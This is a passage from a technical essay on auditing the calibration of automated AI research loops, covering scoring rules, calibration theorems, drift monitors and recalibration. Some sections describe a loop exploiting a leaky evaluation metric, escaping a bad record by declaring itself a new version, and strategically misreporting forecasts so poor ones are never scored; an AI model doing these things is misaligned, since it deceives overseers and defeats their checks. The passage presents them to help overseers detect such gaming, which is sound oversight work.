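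In another test, GPT 5.5 got 24.8% of its top answers right when it updated through the simulation, compared with 31.2% when the researchers asked it each question afresh the day before the question resolved. Anchoring may explain part of that gap, but the agent also worked on only one question at a time in the fresh attempts.

Goel and colleagues also saw agents treat explanations and lessons from their own notes as established facts and then make overconfident mistakes. On the project's website, they describe Qwen3.6 Plus as overconfidently reinforcing its existing predictions, and its score got worse during the simulation. The notes are still worth keeping, because all three models in a separate test did worse when they couldn't write any. Notes sometimes kept an agent from overreacting to a weak search result.

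A loop's latest beliefs don't show an auditor how long it has held them. The file that FutureSim's agents worked from listed only their most recent forecast for each question. An auditor who saw only those forecasts couldn't tell one that an agent had kept for three months despite contrary news from one it had made that morning. The researchers could, because they had the scores for every day.

Research loops can also record a lesson and then not use it. In *Sibyl-AutoResearch*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe early runs of their own system in which useful results were saved to files but did not reliably change the next plan. They now look for "conversions", where a result from one iteration visibly changes a later action. An audit of past runs found eight clear cases, and the change typically came one iteration after the result. The audit didn't count the lessons that the system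 failed to use, so it doesn't give a conversion rate.

Dated forecasts make that rate easy to estimate. If the agent writes "normalisation changes rarely help here" on Monday and on Tuesday gives an ordinary normalisation change a 0.7 chance of helping, the lesson probably had no effect. An auditor can collect every such note and compare the forecasts made before and after it.

### Rewarding a loop for surprise

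Some designers want a loop's beliefs to change. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute, has built a discovery loop around *Bayesian surprise*, which measures how far a result shifts the loop's beliefs. The system asks a language model how plausible a hypothesis is, tests the hypothesis on data, asks again, and favours lines of inquiry where the model's answer changes a lot. An experiment that couldn't change anybody's mind is probably a waste of time, and for a Bayesian, the expected surprise equals the information the experiment is expected to provide.

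Researchers usually define surprise as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the later belief from the earlier one. If the result settles the question, so that the later belief is 0 or 1, this reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability the loop had given to the outcome, which is the log score. A loop rewarded for surprise is therefore rewarded for a higher log score, which a forecaster should try to keep low.

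The 40-run loop would have earned an average of 0.780 nats per run. A loop that forecast 0.5 for the same changes would have earned 0.693, and one that forecast 0.99 every time would have earned 2.31, so the worst forecaster gets the most reward. Even without any intent to exploit the reward, a loop that follows it from one hypothesis to the next will drift towards subjects on which its initial predictions are bad. Those subjects may be good places to look for discoveries, but they may also be ones where the model just lacks knowledge that every specialist has.

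The reward also doesn't depend on whether the second belief is correct. If a bug makes a useless change look like a breakthrough, the result is very surprising, and a loop that believes it gets the full reward. A more careful loop that reran the experiment, found the bug and went back to its first opinion would get no reward.

An overseer could keep the reward and add a check on the loop's first belief, which the loop locks before the test. The overseer then compares the average surprise with the average that the loop's forecasts implied. A forecast of 0.7 implies an expected surprise of 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611 nats, and the 40-run loop averaged 0.780. The excess of 0.169 comes from overconfidence. Like the comparison of movement with uncertainty, this check can't detect errors in forecasts of 0.5. Someone still has to rerun the most surprising experiments, because the calculation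 treats every result as correct.

### A forecaster that is certain of its own calibration

A loop may output a report that it has accounted for all its past results, has corrected for its mistakes and is now well calibrated. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves a theorem that makes such a report almost no evidence that the loop is well calibrated.

If a forecaster takes every probability from one joint distribution over everything that might happen, and learns each outcome before making the next forecast, then the forecaster must assign probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. This means that in any subset of the forecasts that goes on forever, the proportion of successes will come to match the average forecast, as long as the decision to include each forecast is made before its outcome.

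The proof again uses a martingale, the running sum of the chosen forecasts' errors (outcome minus forecast), with the nth error divided by n. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, each error has an expected value of zero given everything that came before, so the errors are uncorrelated. The variance of the sum is therefore at most ¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.41. A martingale with bounded variance converges, and Kronecker's lemma, a standard result, then implies that the plain average of the errors goes to zero.

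The proof doesn't require the forecaster to know anything about the world, so a loop's report that it is calibrated shows at most that it is coherent, meaning that its probabilities don't contradict one another. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane gives the example of a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. That person is coherent and, by the theorem, certain of being calibrated, but the weather will probably prove them wrong within days.

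Dawid found the theorem troubling because it also seems to rule out learning from one's own record. Suppose the loop uses all 40 results and still assigns run 41 a probability of 0.7. It then notices that its earlier 0.7 predictions came true only half the time and changes its answer to 0.5. It has now given one event two different probabilities based on the same information. This is incoherent by the strict rules, under which the loop should attribute its poor record to bad luck.

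Dawid preferred to break the rules. He thought forecasters should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as people treat a computer system for medical diagnosis, which they modify or drop when its predictions clash with reality. He admitted that nothing guarantees better forecasts afterwards. In the interview with Vovk and Shafer, Dawid calls himself "a very untypical Bayesian" and can't recall that Dennis Lindley, the leading British Bayesian of the time, was ever interested in testing Bayesian models.

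A research loop usually doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Kadane pointed out that the forecaster must have a perfect memory, which a loop that overwrites its notes lacks. The forecaster must also have every earlier result before making the next forecast. *A subjectivist view of calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews theorems of this kind and concludes that a coherent forecaster can always expect to be calibrated with that feedback, but not always without it. A loop running several experiments at once doesn't have that feedback. Finally, the theorem is about the infinite long run, so no finite record can contradict it. A loop could be badly calibrated for a year and still coherently expect to be calibrated in the long run.

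Dawid left open whether some distribution could be coherent and also stay calibrated whatever happened. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved that none can. For any forecasting method, suppose the real chance of rain each day depends on the forecast. If the forecast is 0.5 or less, the chance is the forecast plus 0.5. If the forecast is higher, the chance is 1 minus the forecast. It then rains on 70% of the days with a forecast of 0.2 and 30% of the days with a forecast of 0.7, however long the forecasting continues.

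No real evaluator behaves like that. But Oakes showed that a developer can't prove a loop will be calibrated just by describing how it updates. The proof also needs an assumption about the experiments, and the developer can check that assumption only by comparing locked forecasts with outcomes.

### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

Oakes's argument relies on outcomes that can be chosen in response to the forecast. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) let the forecaster choose at random between several forecasts, so that the outcome can't depend on which one is picked. They showed that the forecaster can then bring its stated probabilities arbitrarily close to the observed frequencies, on any sequence of outcomes, without knowing anything about the weather.

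*Calibration*, a later survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game. Nature picks the outcomes, and the forecaster picks probabilities from 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. The forecaster's loss is the calibration error, which is the reliability term in Murphy's split of the Brier score. If nature had to announce its strategy first, the forecaster could work out the real probability each day, round it to the nearest allowed value and have a small loss. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, nature does no worse by going first in a game like this, as long as both sides can randomise. So the forecaster must also have a random strategy that keeps the expected loss small without knowing nature's strategy.

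The guarantee from this proof is weak for short records. With forecasts in steps of 0.1, it only limits the expected calibration error to 0.1, and only after far more than 1,000 forecasts. The overconfident 40-run loop had an error of only 0.04. But a research loop's evaluator isn't designed to defeat its forecasts, so the loop doesn't need such an elaborate strategy and could just report its running success rate. Dawid uses this forecaster as an example and notes that it will end up calibrated whenever the success rate settles, even if the outcomes follow a pattern that its forecasts miss completely.

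More demanding tests don't solve the problem. Suppose a test reaches a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Foster and Vohra report Alvaro Sandroni's proof that a forecaster who knows the test, but nothing about the subject, can pass it just as reliably. This may be very hard in practice, because there is at least one quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers efficiently. Still, a pass can't show by itself that a loop understands its experiments.

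Tests that compare forecasters work better, and the survey describes some that can tell an informed forecaster from an uninformed one when both forecast the same events. An auditor can compare the loop in this way with its baselines and with the fresh copy of its model, though a win means little if neither forecaster is informed.

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) concludes that calibration scores can't identify expertise and that Brier scores should be used instead. In its example, it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and another always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25.

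They also give a simple method for removing another forecaster's calibration error as the record grows. It replaces each forecast of 0.9, for example, with the success rate so far of that forecaster's earlier 0.9s. In the long run, the corrected forecasts have a Brier score no worse than the original forecasts would have had with perfect calibration. For the loop that forecast 0.9 or 0.5, that perfectly calibrated score is 0.16, compared with its actual 0.21. For the loop that always forecasts 0.7, the corrected forecasts are a running success rate, and the perfectly calibrated score is 0.25 because a constant forecast shows no expertise. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that the same correction works for a wide class of other proper scores, though not for the log score.

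### Errors that cancel

Suppose a loop gives each of 40 changes a 0.5 chance of working. In the first half of the night 15 of 20 work, and in the second half 5 of 20 do. The forecasts were too low in the first half and too high in the second, but the total is 20 of 40, exactly as forecast. The Brier score is 0.25, the calibration error and average revision are both zero, and movement equals the reduction in uncertainty. Even forecasting from the running success rate scores 2.4 bits worse than the loop on the log score.

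Yet the loop's forecasts were wrong all night. They were much too pessimistic early on and much too optimistic later, when they predicted twice as many successes as occurred. Forecasts of 0.75 and then 0.25 would have scored 0.19.

The auditor can detect the problem by applying the significance test to each half separately. Z is +2.24 for the first half and −2.24 for the second. Their squares sum to about 10, a total that a calibrated loop would reach only about 0.7% of the time. As before, the auditor has to choose the split without seeing the outcomes.

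Time is only one way to split the record. If the 20 early changes had been to the optimiser and the 20 late ones to the model's architecture, the same numbers would show that the loop underrates one kind of change and overrates the other. Foster and Vohra give a subtler case, in which the daily outcomes run 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and the forecast is always 0.5. The forecast matches the frequency of 1s overall, on odd-numbered days and on even-numbered days. But the outcome after two 0s in a row is always 1, so checking only the days that follow two 0s shows that the forecast is too low on those days.

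Checking many splits raises the number of false alarms. With ten independent splits and a 5% limit for each, a perfectly calibrated loop would fail at least one about 40% of the time. It seems best to choose three or four splits that reflect how the loop works, such as early versus late, the kind of change, and whether the previous change succeeded, and to set a stricter limit for each.

### A faulty metric that forecast and outcome share

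An error in the recorded outcomes will stay hidden however the record is split. Suppose a bug in the evaluation code lets some changes expose some of the validation text to the model. The loop finds that these changes improve the metric, so it proposes 20 more and gives each a 0.9 chance of success. The metric improves in 18 cases, so the loop looks perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.09. If a correct metric would have improved in only 8 of the 20, the same forecasts should have scored 0.49.

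Learning makes this worse. As the loop learns how the faulty metric behaves, its forecasts of the metric improve, and an auditor will trust the loop more. Its notes will also be consistent, because the faulty metric pushes its errors in the same direction. FutureSearch argues that a set of forecasts that is consistent but wrong takes effort to produce, because the errors have to be coordinated. That may be true of forecasts about world events, but it isn't true of a research loop whose errors come from one faulty metric.

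A loop may even find the fault and carry on. Wang and colleagues list this as a common failure of automated research, in which a pilot run exposes a broken metric but the next plan still relies on it. In one of their own runs, an attempt to replicate work on sparse autoencoders (tools for finding features inside a neural network), the draft paper got a strong score for its writing, but the results behind it had duplicate files, a mismatch in the number of features and a missing control.

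Fixing this requires a measurement that the loop didn't optimise. For the economic forecasts, a method that looked 19% better than the simple average during the search was 9% worse on Shin's holdout. An overseer could have the loop lock two forecasts for each change, one for the usual metric and one for a second metric written by different people and based on different data. Once the forecasts are locked, the overseer can choose a random sample of the runs and compute the second metric for them. If the loop keeps predicting the first metric well and the second one badly, it may have learned mostly the first metric's quirks.

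Planted experiments take even less work. The overseer can resubmit the current best code with only a comment changed, or submit a version with a known defect, and see what the evaluator returns. If the defective version sets a new record, the forecasts resolved with that evaluator need to be resolved again.

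## Following calibration as the loop changes itself

A research loop changes as its forecast record grows. It adds to its notes after almost every experiment, its overseer may rewrite the prompt or switch to a newer model, and some loops retrain their own weights. Two forecasts of 0.7 made a few days apart may therefore come from systems that have little in common.

### Whose record it is

Dawid's rule allows a single record for all of the loop's forecasts. That record shows how well the whole operation forecasts, including its upgrades, so it is useful for deciding whether to keep funding the loop. Deciding whether to believe a forecast of 0.7 made tonight requires the record of the version that made it. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) studies agents that estimate their confidence from a bank of past episodes, and notes that as an agent improves, its older episodes gradually become,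 in effect, the record of a different model.

The overseer could keep one record per version instead, but then has to decide what counts as a version. If every new line in the notes started a new version, each version would have only one forecast. It seems more practical to treat routine note-taking as part of the forecaster, and to start a new version when someone changes the model, the prompt, the weights or the way the loop reads its notes. The overseer should set this rule beforehand and be the one to apply it, because a loop that could declare itself a new version could escape a bad record.

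Some model changes are unannounced. Providers update models under unchanged names, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out, and Ji and Ding say that the model names in their own study are aliases, not frozen checkpoints. An overseer can watch for such changes by giving the model the same old proposals every day and comparing its forecasts. This also requires what *A Calibrated Instrument* calls a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to estimate how much of the difference is noise. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, suggests measuring how often two successive versions choose different outcomes for the same requests. A high rate may only mean that the update helped, but the overseer can inspect the cases where the versions differ.

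The most informative option is to have the old and new versions forecast the same experiments. The overseer keeps a copy of the old model, prompt and notes, and locks its forecast alongside the new version's, as with the fresh copy of the model. Suppose a loop's forecasts of 0.7 used to come true 70% of the time and, after an update, come true only half the time. If the old version also gives the new experiments 0.7, they have probably become harder and neither version has noticed. If the old version gives them 0.5, the update probably did the damage. Neither of the other records can separate these two explanations. (To test a change of model alone, the overseer should give the old model the current notes.)

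### A long good record can hide a bad night

Suppose a loop makes 200 forecasts of 0.7 and 140 of them come true, exactly as they should. Then someone updates the loop, and its next 40 forecasts are the familiar record of 0.7s with 20 successes. The calibration test on the whole record gives

Z = (160 − 168) / √(240 × 0.7 × 0.3) = −8 / 7.10 = −1.13,

which is unremarkable. On the last 40 forecasts alone, it gives −2.76. The shortfall is eight successes in both calculations, but over 240 forecasts a shortfall of eight is quite likely to be luck.

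Betting against the forecasts doesn't solve the problem. The sceptic who bets on 0.5 from the first run has less than a ten-millionth of a dollar left after the 200 good forecasts, and the next 40 runs multiply that by only 32.7. The sceptic who bets on the running success rate ends with about 14 cents.

An overseer could look only at recent forecasts, give old forecasts less weight, or start again at each new version of the loop. The weighted test multiplies each forecast's error by its weight, and its variance by the square of its weight. The table assumes that successes are spread evenly within the good stretch and within the bad one.

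| Forecasts tested | Z |
|---|---|
| All 240 | −1.13 |
| Last 100 | −1.75 |
| Last 40 | −2.76 |
| Last 20 | −1.95 |
| All, with weights that shrink by 3% per run | about −2.5 |
| All since the update | −2.76 |

A window of 40 looks ideal here only because the bad stretch lasted exactly 40 runs. A longer window mixes in good forecasts, and a shorter one has too little data. Fading weights do nearly as well even if no one knows when the bad stretch began, so they seem a better default than a window of arbitrary length.

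### Paying for the extra looks

Each time the check starts afresh, a calibrated loop has another chance to fail it. A series of 700 experiments contains 17 separate windows of 40. With limits of ±1.96, a perfectly calibrated loop that always forecasts 0.7 would fail in at least one of them about 62% of the time, and more often if the overseer also checked overlapping windows. Fading weights have the same problem, because old results count for less and less and each new experiment gives the weighted total another chance to cross the limit.

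Stricter limits reduce the false alarms but also make real miscalibration harder to detect. Keeping the overall rate at 5% across the 17 windows requires limits of about ±3, which the 40-run record would pass.

Choosing the window automatically doesn't solve this problem. ADWIN, a popular method, lengthens or shortens its window as the data change. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) explains that ADWIN limits false alarms within a single window, but not over a stream that keeps growing. The paper proposes a monitor that, like the betting tests, allows checks at any time.

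With betting, the overseer can split the first dollar among sceptics who start at different runs. Suppose six sceptics get equal shares and start at runs 1, 41, 81, 121, 161 and 201. After run 240 they have about $5.70 between them, nearly all of it won by the one who started at run 201. If the loop kept failing half the time, their total would pass the $20 alarm threshold about 15 runs later. A single sceptic who knew to start at run 201 with the whole dollar would have $32.70 after run 240.

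Version changes are easier to handle because the overseer knows their dates. If the overseer expects five versions and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, each version can have its own sceptic, who starts with $1 and raises an alarm on reaching $100. Against a loop as overconfident as the one in the example, the sceptic would reach $100 after about 53 runs, compared with about 34 to reach $20. If a false alarm takes up only an hour of someone's time, it would also be reasonable to accept a 5% risk for each version and set the alarm at $20.

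Real monitors miss a lot even with more data. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) tested a betting monitor on a robot's stream of estimates, with 20 simulated runs at each level of drift. The monitor raised no alarms under mild drift, as intended, but it caught high drift in only 9 of 20 runs. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) tried restarting a confidence sequence every 2,000 observations while the difference between two models drifted. Under sudden bursts of drift, the restarted interval missed its target 6.5% of the time, close to the intended 5%, while one that never restarted missed a moving target 15.6% of the time. But collecting 2,000 observations would take almost three times as many experiments as Karpathy's whole run.

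Many drift detectors compare recent behaviour with an early reference period, which is risky when the decline starts immediately. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), performance began to fall at the first turn of a conversation, before any reference period could end. One alarm rule, tested on two models, signalled in 27 of 36 conversations with a planned change and in 9 of 24 without one. A forecast record needs no reference period because its probabilities can be checked directly against outcomes. If a loop gives each of its changes a 0.7 chance of working and only half work from the first night, the calibration test can detect the error even though the loop was never well calibrated.

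### Calibration drift in hospitals

*Calibration drift* is a change over time in the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Medical researchers have long studied it in clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk from facts such as age and medical history. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) tested seven models, built from admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003, on the next nine years of patients. All seven kept their ability to rank patients by risk but increasingly overstated that risk, the regression models more than the machine-learning ones, whose overstatement stayed small.

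The patients had changed, and the share who developed the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. The paper also describes a larger failure by EuroSCORE, a model for heart surgery. At the start of a study of British and Irish patients, EuroSCORE predicted an average death rate of 5.6%, when the actual rate was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and the actual rate was 2.8%.

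A research loop produces this kind of drift by succeeding, because each accepted change uses up some of the room for improvement and makes the next one less likely to help. Ji and Ding examined the public logs of AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve the code behind published machine-learning papers. The share of its changes that helped fell from 70% in the first two iterations to 43% from the sixth onwards, and the average gain from a helpful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. A loop that kept forecasting a 70% chance that each change would help would have started out well calibrated and become badly overconfident.

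### Small declines that add up

The forecaster can also get worse through a series of updates that each look harmless. Drug researchers call the equivalent problem *bio-creep*. A new drug gains approval by being almost as good as the last one, the next only has to be almost as good as that one, and after several approvals the standard has fallen a long way.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They judged each model by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A developer kept proposing models that were 2.5 percentage points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. An update could pass if tests showed it was no more than 5 points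 worse on either measure and better on at least one.

| Compare each update with | Updates approved, on average | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 0 | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| The latest approved version | about 9 | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| Every earlier approved version | about 1 | 77.8% | 78.1% |

Comparing updates only with the first version isn't safe either. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Using the first version as the only comparison led to about 42 approved updates and a final sensitivity of 74.9%, because models that had lost much of the earlier progress could still outperform the weak original. Comparing with the latest version worked well in this simulation, with a final sensitivity of 80.1%.

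An overseer could therefore have several old versions of the loop keep making forecasts alongside the current one. Three or four would probably be enough, including the original and the best so far. Feng and colleagues warn that their error guarantees fail if the ranking of versions keeps changing, which may happen in a loop that moves from one kind of experiment to another.

Notes can cause the same decline. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) compared an agent with a copy of itself that had one extra lesson in memory. Many lessons helped on similar tasks but hurt on tasks near the edge of where the lesson applied, and broad lessons did more harm than specific ones. Errors accumulated as the agent wrote more lessons, especially when each lesson was tested only on the task that prompted it. A research loop makes a similar mistake when it writes a lesson as broad as "normalisation changes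 rarely help" after one failure.

### Judgment late in a research loop

*Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, July 2026) is the best evidence on how a research agent's judgment changes over a run. In it, a model comparing proposed changes became much less accurate but more willing to give a verdict after three successes had accumulated.

The test consists of 366 pairs of real changes from 39 AutoSOTA tasks. In 296 pairs, both changes started from the same accepted code, and one had improved the metric while the other had not. In the other 70, both changes had improved it, and the model had to pick the one with the larger gain. The figures are averages over three judge models.

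Ji and Ding then gave the judge different kinds of history for the late decisions. Its accuracy rose from 56.9% to 70.8% with a full list of past attempts, to 74.1% with notes reflecting on past attempts, and to 80.9% with a written summary. The best result, 83.5%, came from showing only the past attempts most similar to the current proposals, each labeled by whether it had worked. Adding the recorded reasons for failures lowered accuracy to 80.6%.

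All of these percentages leave out the pairs on which the judge gave no verdict. Multiplying accuracy by the share of pairs decided puts them back:

| | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, no history | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Late, no history | 48% | 37% | 15% |
| Late, similar past attempts | 64% | 13% | 23% |

On late pairs that the judge decided both with and without the history, adding the history raised its accuracy from 63.4% to 82.5%, so the improvement didn't come just from declining hard cases.

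Accuracy on decided pairs isn't a proper score either, because like the hit rate it ignores how confident each verdict was. A judge could get 100% by deciding only the easiest pair and passing on the rest. The drop in accuracy also doesn't measure calibration, because the judge counted as "willing to decide" whenever it picked the same winner after the researchers swapped the order of the proposals. But if the judge had attached a probability of 0.83 to every verdict, its Brier score would have been 0.14 on the early verdicts and 0.31 on the late ones without history, which is worse than the 0.25 for always giving 0.5. The judge's replies include a confidence between 0.5 and 1, but Rehearse uses it only to break ties. A loop could lock that number for every comparison, including those it would otherwise leave undecided, and grade it.

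Late decisions may also be harder. The two changes in each main pair share a starting point, but late pairs differ from early ones in the kinds of change they contain and in how much room is left for improvement. Ji and Ding accept that comparing early and late decisions doesn't prove that accumulated success causes the decline. The comparison between kinds of history is stronger evidence, because every version of the judge faced the same late decisions.

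The live runs suggest that better judgment helps in practice. On Karpathy's language-model task, loops ran 100 experiments of 30 minutes each, and Ji and Ding repeated each set-up five times. The ordinary loop improved the metric by 7.1% on average. Proposing five changes and running the first gave 6.9%, having the judge choose gave 8.4%, and adding the history of similar attempts gave 10.7%. On an image-classification task, the full method improved accuracy by 2.85%, versus 2.10% for the ordinary loop. On a time-series task, it reduced error by 54.0%, versus 40.1%. The budgets don't include the 20 judge calls needed to choose each experiment. The live runs recorded no graded probabilities, so we can't tell whether the loop's confidence stayed accurate.

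### Models trained on their own answers

When a loop changes its weights, its confidence can shift even if it learns nothing. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026), published in November, shows this in a small experiment. A 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 3,000 trivia questions and trained on its own answers, repeating this for five rounds. The researchers tested each version on the same 600 multiple-choice questions.

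Accuracy fell only slightly, from 57.3% to 56.7%. Any rise in confidence was harder to measure, because the original model was already 96% confident on average and had little room to rise. The researchers therefore calibrated it first by raising its *temperature*, a number that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. After five rounds, with the same temperature, the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.9 percentage points.

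Its most confident fifth of answers also got worse, with accuracy falling from 86.7% to 80.0%. An overseer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed this decline in the answers people are most likely to act on.

Training a model on its own answers doesn't have to make it more confident. If it gives answer y a probability p(y) and trains on exact samples from those probabilities, the average push on its parameters is

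Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0.

Sumit and colleagues traced the change to two common shortcuts that break this equality. The loop trained on each answer twice, which pulled the model towards that answer. It also discarded unlikely words when generating answers, which made the model seem more certain in the training data than it was. Training on each answer once removed most of the effect. When they removed both shortcuts, the spread of the model's probabilities on its own answers stayed steady, though they ran that version only once.

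They also recalibrated the model without using correct answers. After each round, they chose the temperature that gave the model the same average *entropy* (how spread out its probabilities are) as the calibrated original. This made no difference for ordinary self-training, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.090 with either temperature. It helped much more when a training method had badly miscalibrated the model. For one method that made the model underconfident, it reduced the gap from 0.147 to 0.094, close to the 0.091 they got using the answers.

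I would be wary of applying this to a research loop's forecasts, since forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3 have the same entropy. If the success rate fell from 70% to 30%, matching entropy would leave the 0.7 forecasts unchanged. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) found a related limit in agents that grade their own memories: a correction that ignores the true outcomes can't fix grades that are inflated by different amounts. Research loops should use real outcomes, which they get within minutes or days.

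*Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, found that overconfidence rose without any retraining. Two small Llama-based models criticised and revised their own answers for several rounds, and their high-confidence answers became less accurate. The study also compared calibrating before the revisions, after them, and after every round. The abstract recommends calibrating after every round, but the results and conclusion favour calibrating once at the end, so the paper is poor evidence for either schedule. Both models are also much weaker than current ones.

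### When to recalibrate

*Recalibration* replaces a loop's stated probability with a corrected one, based on how its earlier forecasts turned out. The usual method in medicine fits two numbers, a and b:

log-odds of corrected forecast = a + b × log-odds of stated forecast,

where the log-odds of p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Take the loop whose forecasts of 0.9 came true 80% of the time and whose forecasts of 0.5 came true 20% of the time. The values a = −1.39 and b = 1.26 correct both exactly. They also give an answer for a forecast the loop has never made, turning 0.7 into 0.42. If a loop has only ever said 0.7, the record can't determine b, and the overseer can only shift the forecast up or down.

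Recalibration would have done little for the late judge in Rehearse, because treating its verdicts as 57% likely to be correct would have been accurate but not very useful. Better history, however, improved its discrimination.

How much data to use is a harder choice. Recalibrating on all 240 forecasts would change a forecast of 0.7 to 0.67, while using only the last 40 would change it to 0.5. The table shows how much each choice would add to the expected Brier score at different future success rates.

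| Read 0.7 as | If the rate is 0.7 | If the rate is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.040 |
| 0.67 | 0.001 | 0.028 |
| 0.6 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0 |

Correcting to 0.6 limits the damage either way, which seems right until more results come in.

*Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) names the two risks. *Type I regret*, which rises when updates are too eager, is how much worse the corrected forecasts score than the original model's would have. *Type II regret*, which rises when updates are too slow, is how much worse they score than the best series of corrections in hindsight. The paper's method starts close to the existing correction and moves further as evidence accumulates. In simulations with 500 patients arriving one at a time, it reduced an index of miscalibration from 0.828 to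 0.265, where zero is ideal. A variant that allows for occasional shifts reached 0.241.

Hospitals often recalibrate on a fixed schedule, but Davis and colleagues recommend responding to rapid drift as well. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models for COVID-19 patients that responded in this way. The system checked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients, moved that window forward 500 patients at a time, and updated a model when its miscalibration passed a threshold. The models stayed well calibrated through several waves of the pandemic. In *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024) add that teams should prepare for changes they know are coming, and that a statistically significant drift may be too small to matter.

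I'd recalibrate a research loop after an alarm, and after any planned version change once the new version has 30 or 40 outcomes. Before a new version goes live, it can forecast some of last month's experiments as a backtest to get a rough first correction. The overseer should fit each correction only to past outcomes and lock it before the next experiment, because correcting an old forecast with later results would be another way of overwriting it.

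The record must keep the loop's uncorrected forecasts alongside the corrected ones. The next correction has to be fitted to the uncorrected forecasts, and the guarantee on Type I regret requires being able to return to the original model. An auditor also needs the uncorrected forecasts to detect drift in the loop. If its forecasts rose from 0.7 to 0.9 while its changes still worked half the time, a good correction would turn both into 0.5, and the corrected record would look steady.

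Keeping both also prevents correcting the same error twice. Suppose the overseer has been correcting the loop's forecasts of 0.7 to 0.5, and the loop then learns from its record and starts forecasting 0.5 in those cases. The old correction would lower 0.5 to 0.3. The overseer could see from the uncorrected forecasts that the loop had fixed the error and that the correction was now causing a new one.

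## Scoring forecasts when the loop chooses its own experiments

A correction fitted to past outcomes can draw only on experiments that ran, and the loop's own forecasts help decide which experiments those are.

Suppose every change a loop proposes has a 30% chance of working, but the loop arbitrarily forecasts 0.2 for half of them and 0.4 for the other half. Its forecasts are right on average. If it runs only the changes it rated 0.4, about 30% of them will work, and the overseer will conclude that the loop is overconfident. Lowering every forecast by 0.1 would correct the 0.4s but turn the 0.2s into 0.1s, when they should go up to 0.3. The overseer can't learn this from the record, because the changes rated 0.2 are never run. Real systems have the same gap. According to Kanke, one automated research system runs only its best-supported hypotheses in full, so nobody learns at full scale whether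 it was right about the rest.

### How a bad forecast can improve the score

That loop gained nothing from its mistake, but a loop that optimizes its score can sometimes improve it by deliberately misreporting a forecast. Suppose experiment A has a 0.5 chance of success and experiment B has a 0.05 chance. The loop estimates both chances correctly and runs whichever experiment has the higher forecast. If it reports honestly, A runs and the expected Brier score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it instead gives A a forecast of 0.01, B runs, and the honest forecast for B has an expected score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The false forecast is never scored because A never runs, and it reduces the expected penalty by about four-fifths.

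The expected number of successes in 40 turns falls from 20 to 2. The record still looks perfectly calibrated, because experiments given a 0.05 chance of success do succeed 5% of the time, and a sceptic who bet against the forecasts at those odds would gain nothing on average.

The proof that the Brier score is proper assumes that the forecast does not affect which experiment is run. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give the example of a forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict. The forecaster announces a terrible jam there, every driver takes the more predictable Route B, and the forecast for Route A is never tested. They also prove that no ordinary scoring rule remains proper for every way in which forecasts might influence the choice.

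Subtracting a baseline's score doesn't help, because a loop that reports its true probabilities still has an expected advantage equal to the squared difference between its forecast and the baseline's. If the baseline always forecasts 0.5, experiment A, with a 0.5 chance of success, scores nothing, and B, with a 0.05 chance, scores 0.2025. If the baseline is the loop's running success rate, the loop scores best by switching between A and B, which keeps the rate near 0.275 and yields about 0.05 per experiment. A loop that ran A every time, the sensible choice, would score almost nothing.

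### Random runs and weighted scores

Economists ran into this problem with *decision markets*, where people bet on what would happen under each of several options and a decision maker then picks one. Robin Hanson proposed them in 1999, with bets on the unchosen options cancelled. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that cancelling these bets gives forecasters a reason to make false forecasts, much as the loop did for A.

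Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, set out a remedy. The decision maker gives every option some chance of being chosen, draws one at random, and divides its score by the chance it had. Let wᵢ be the chance that experiment i runs and Sᵢ its expected Brier score if it does. The expected total is

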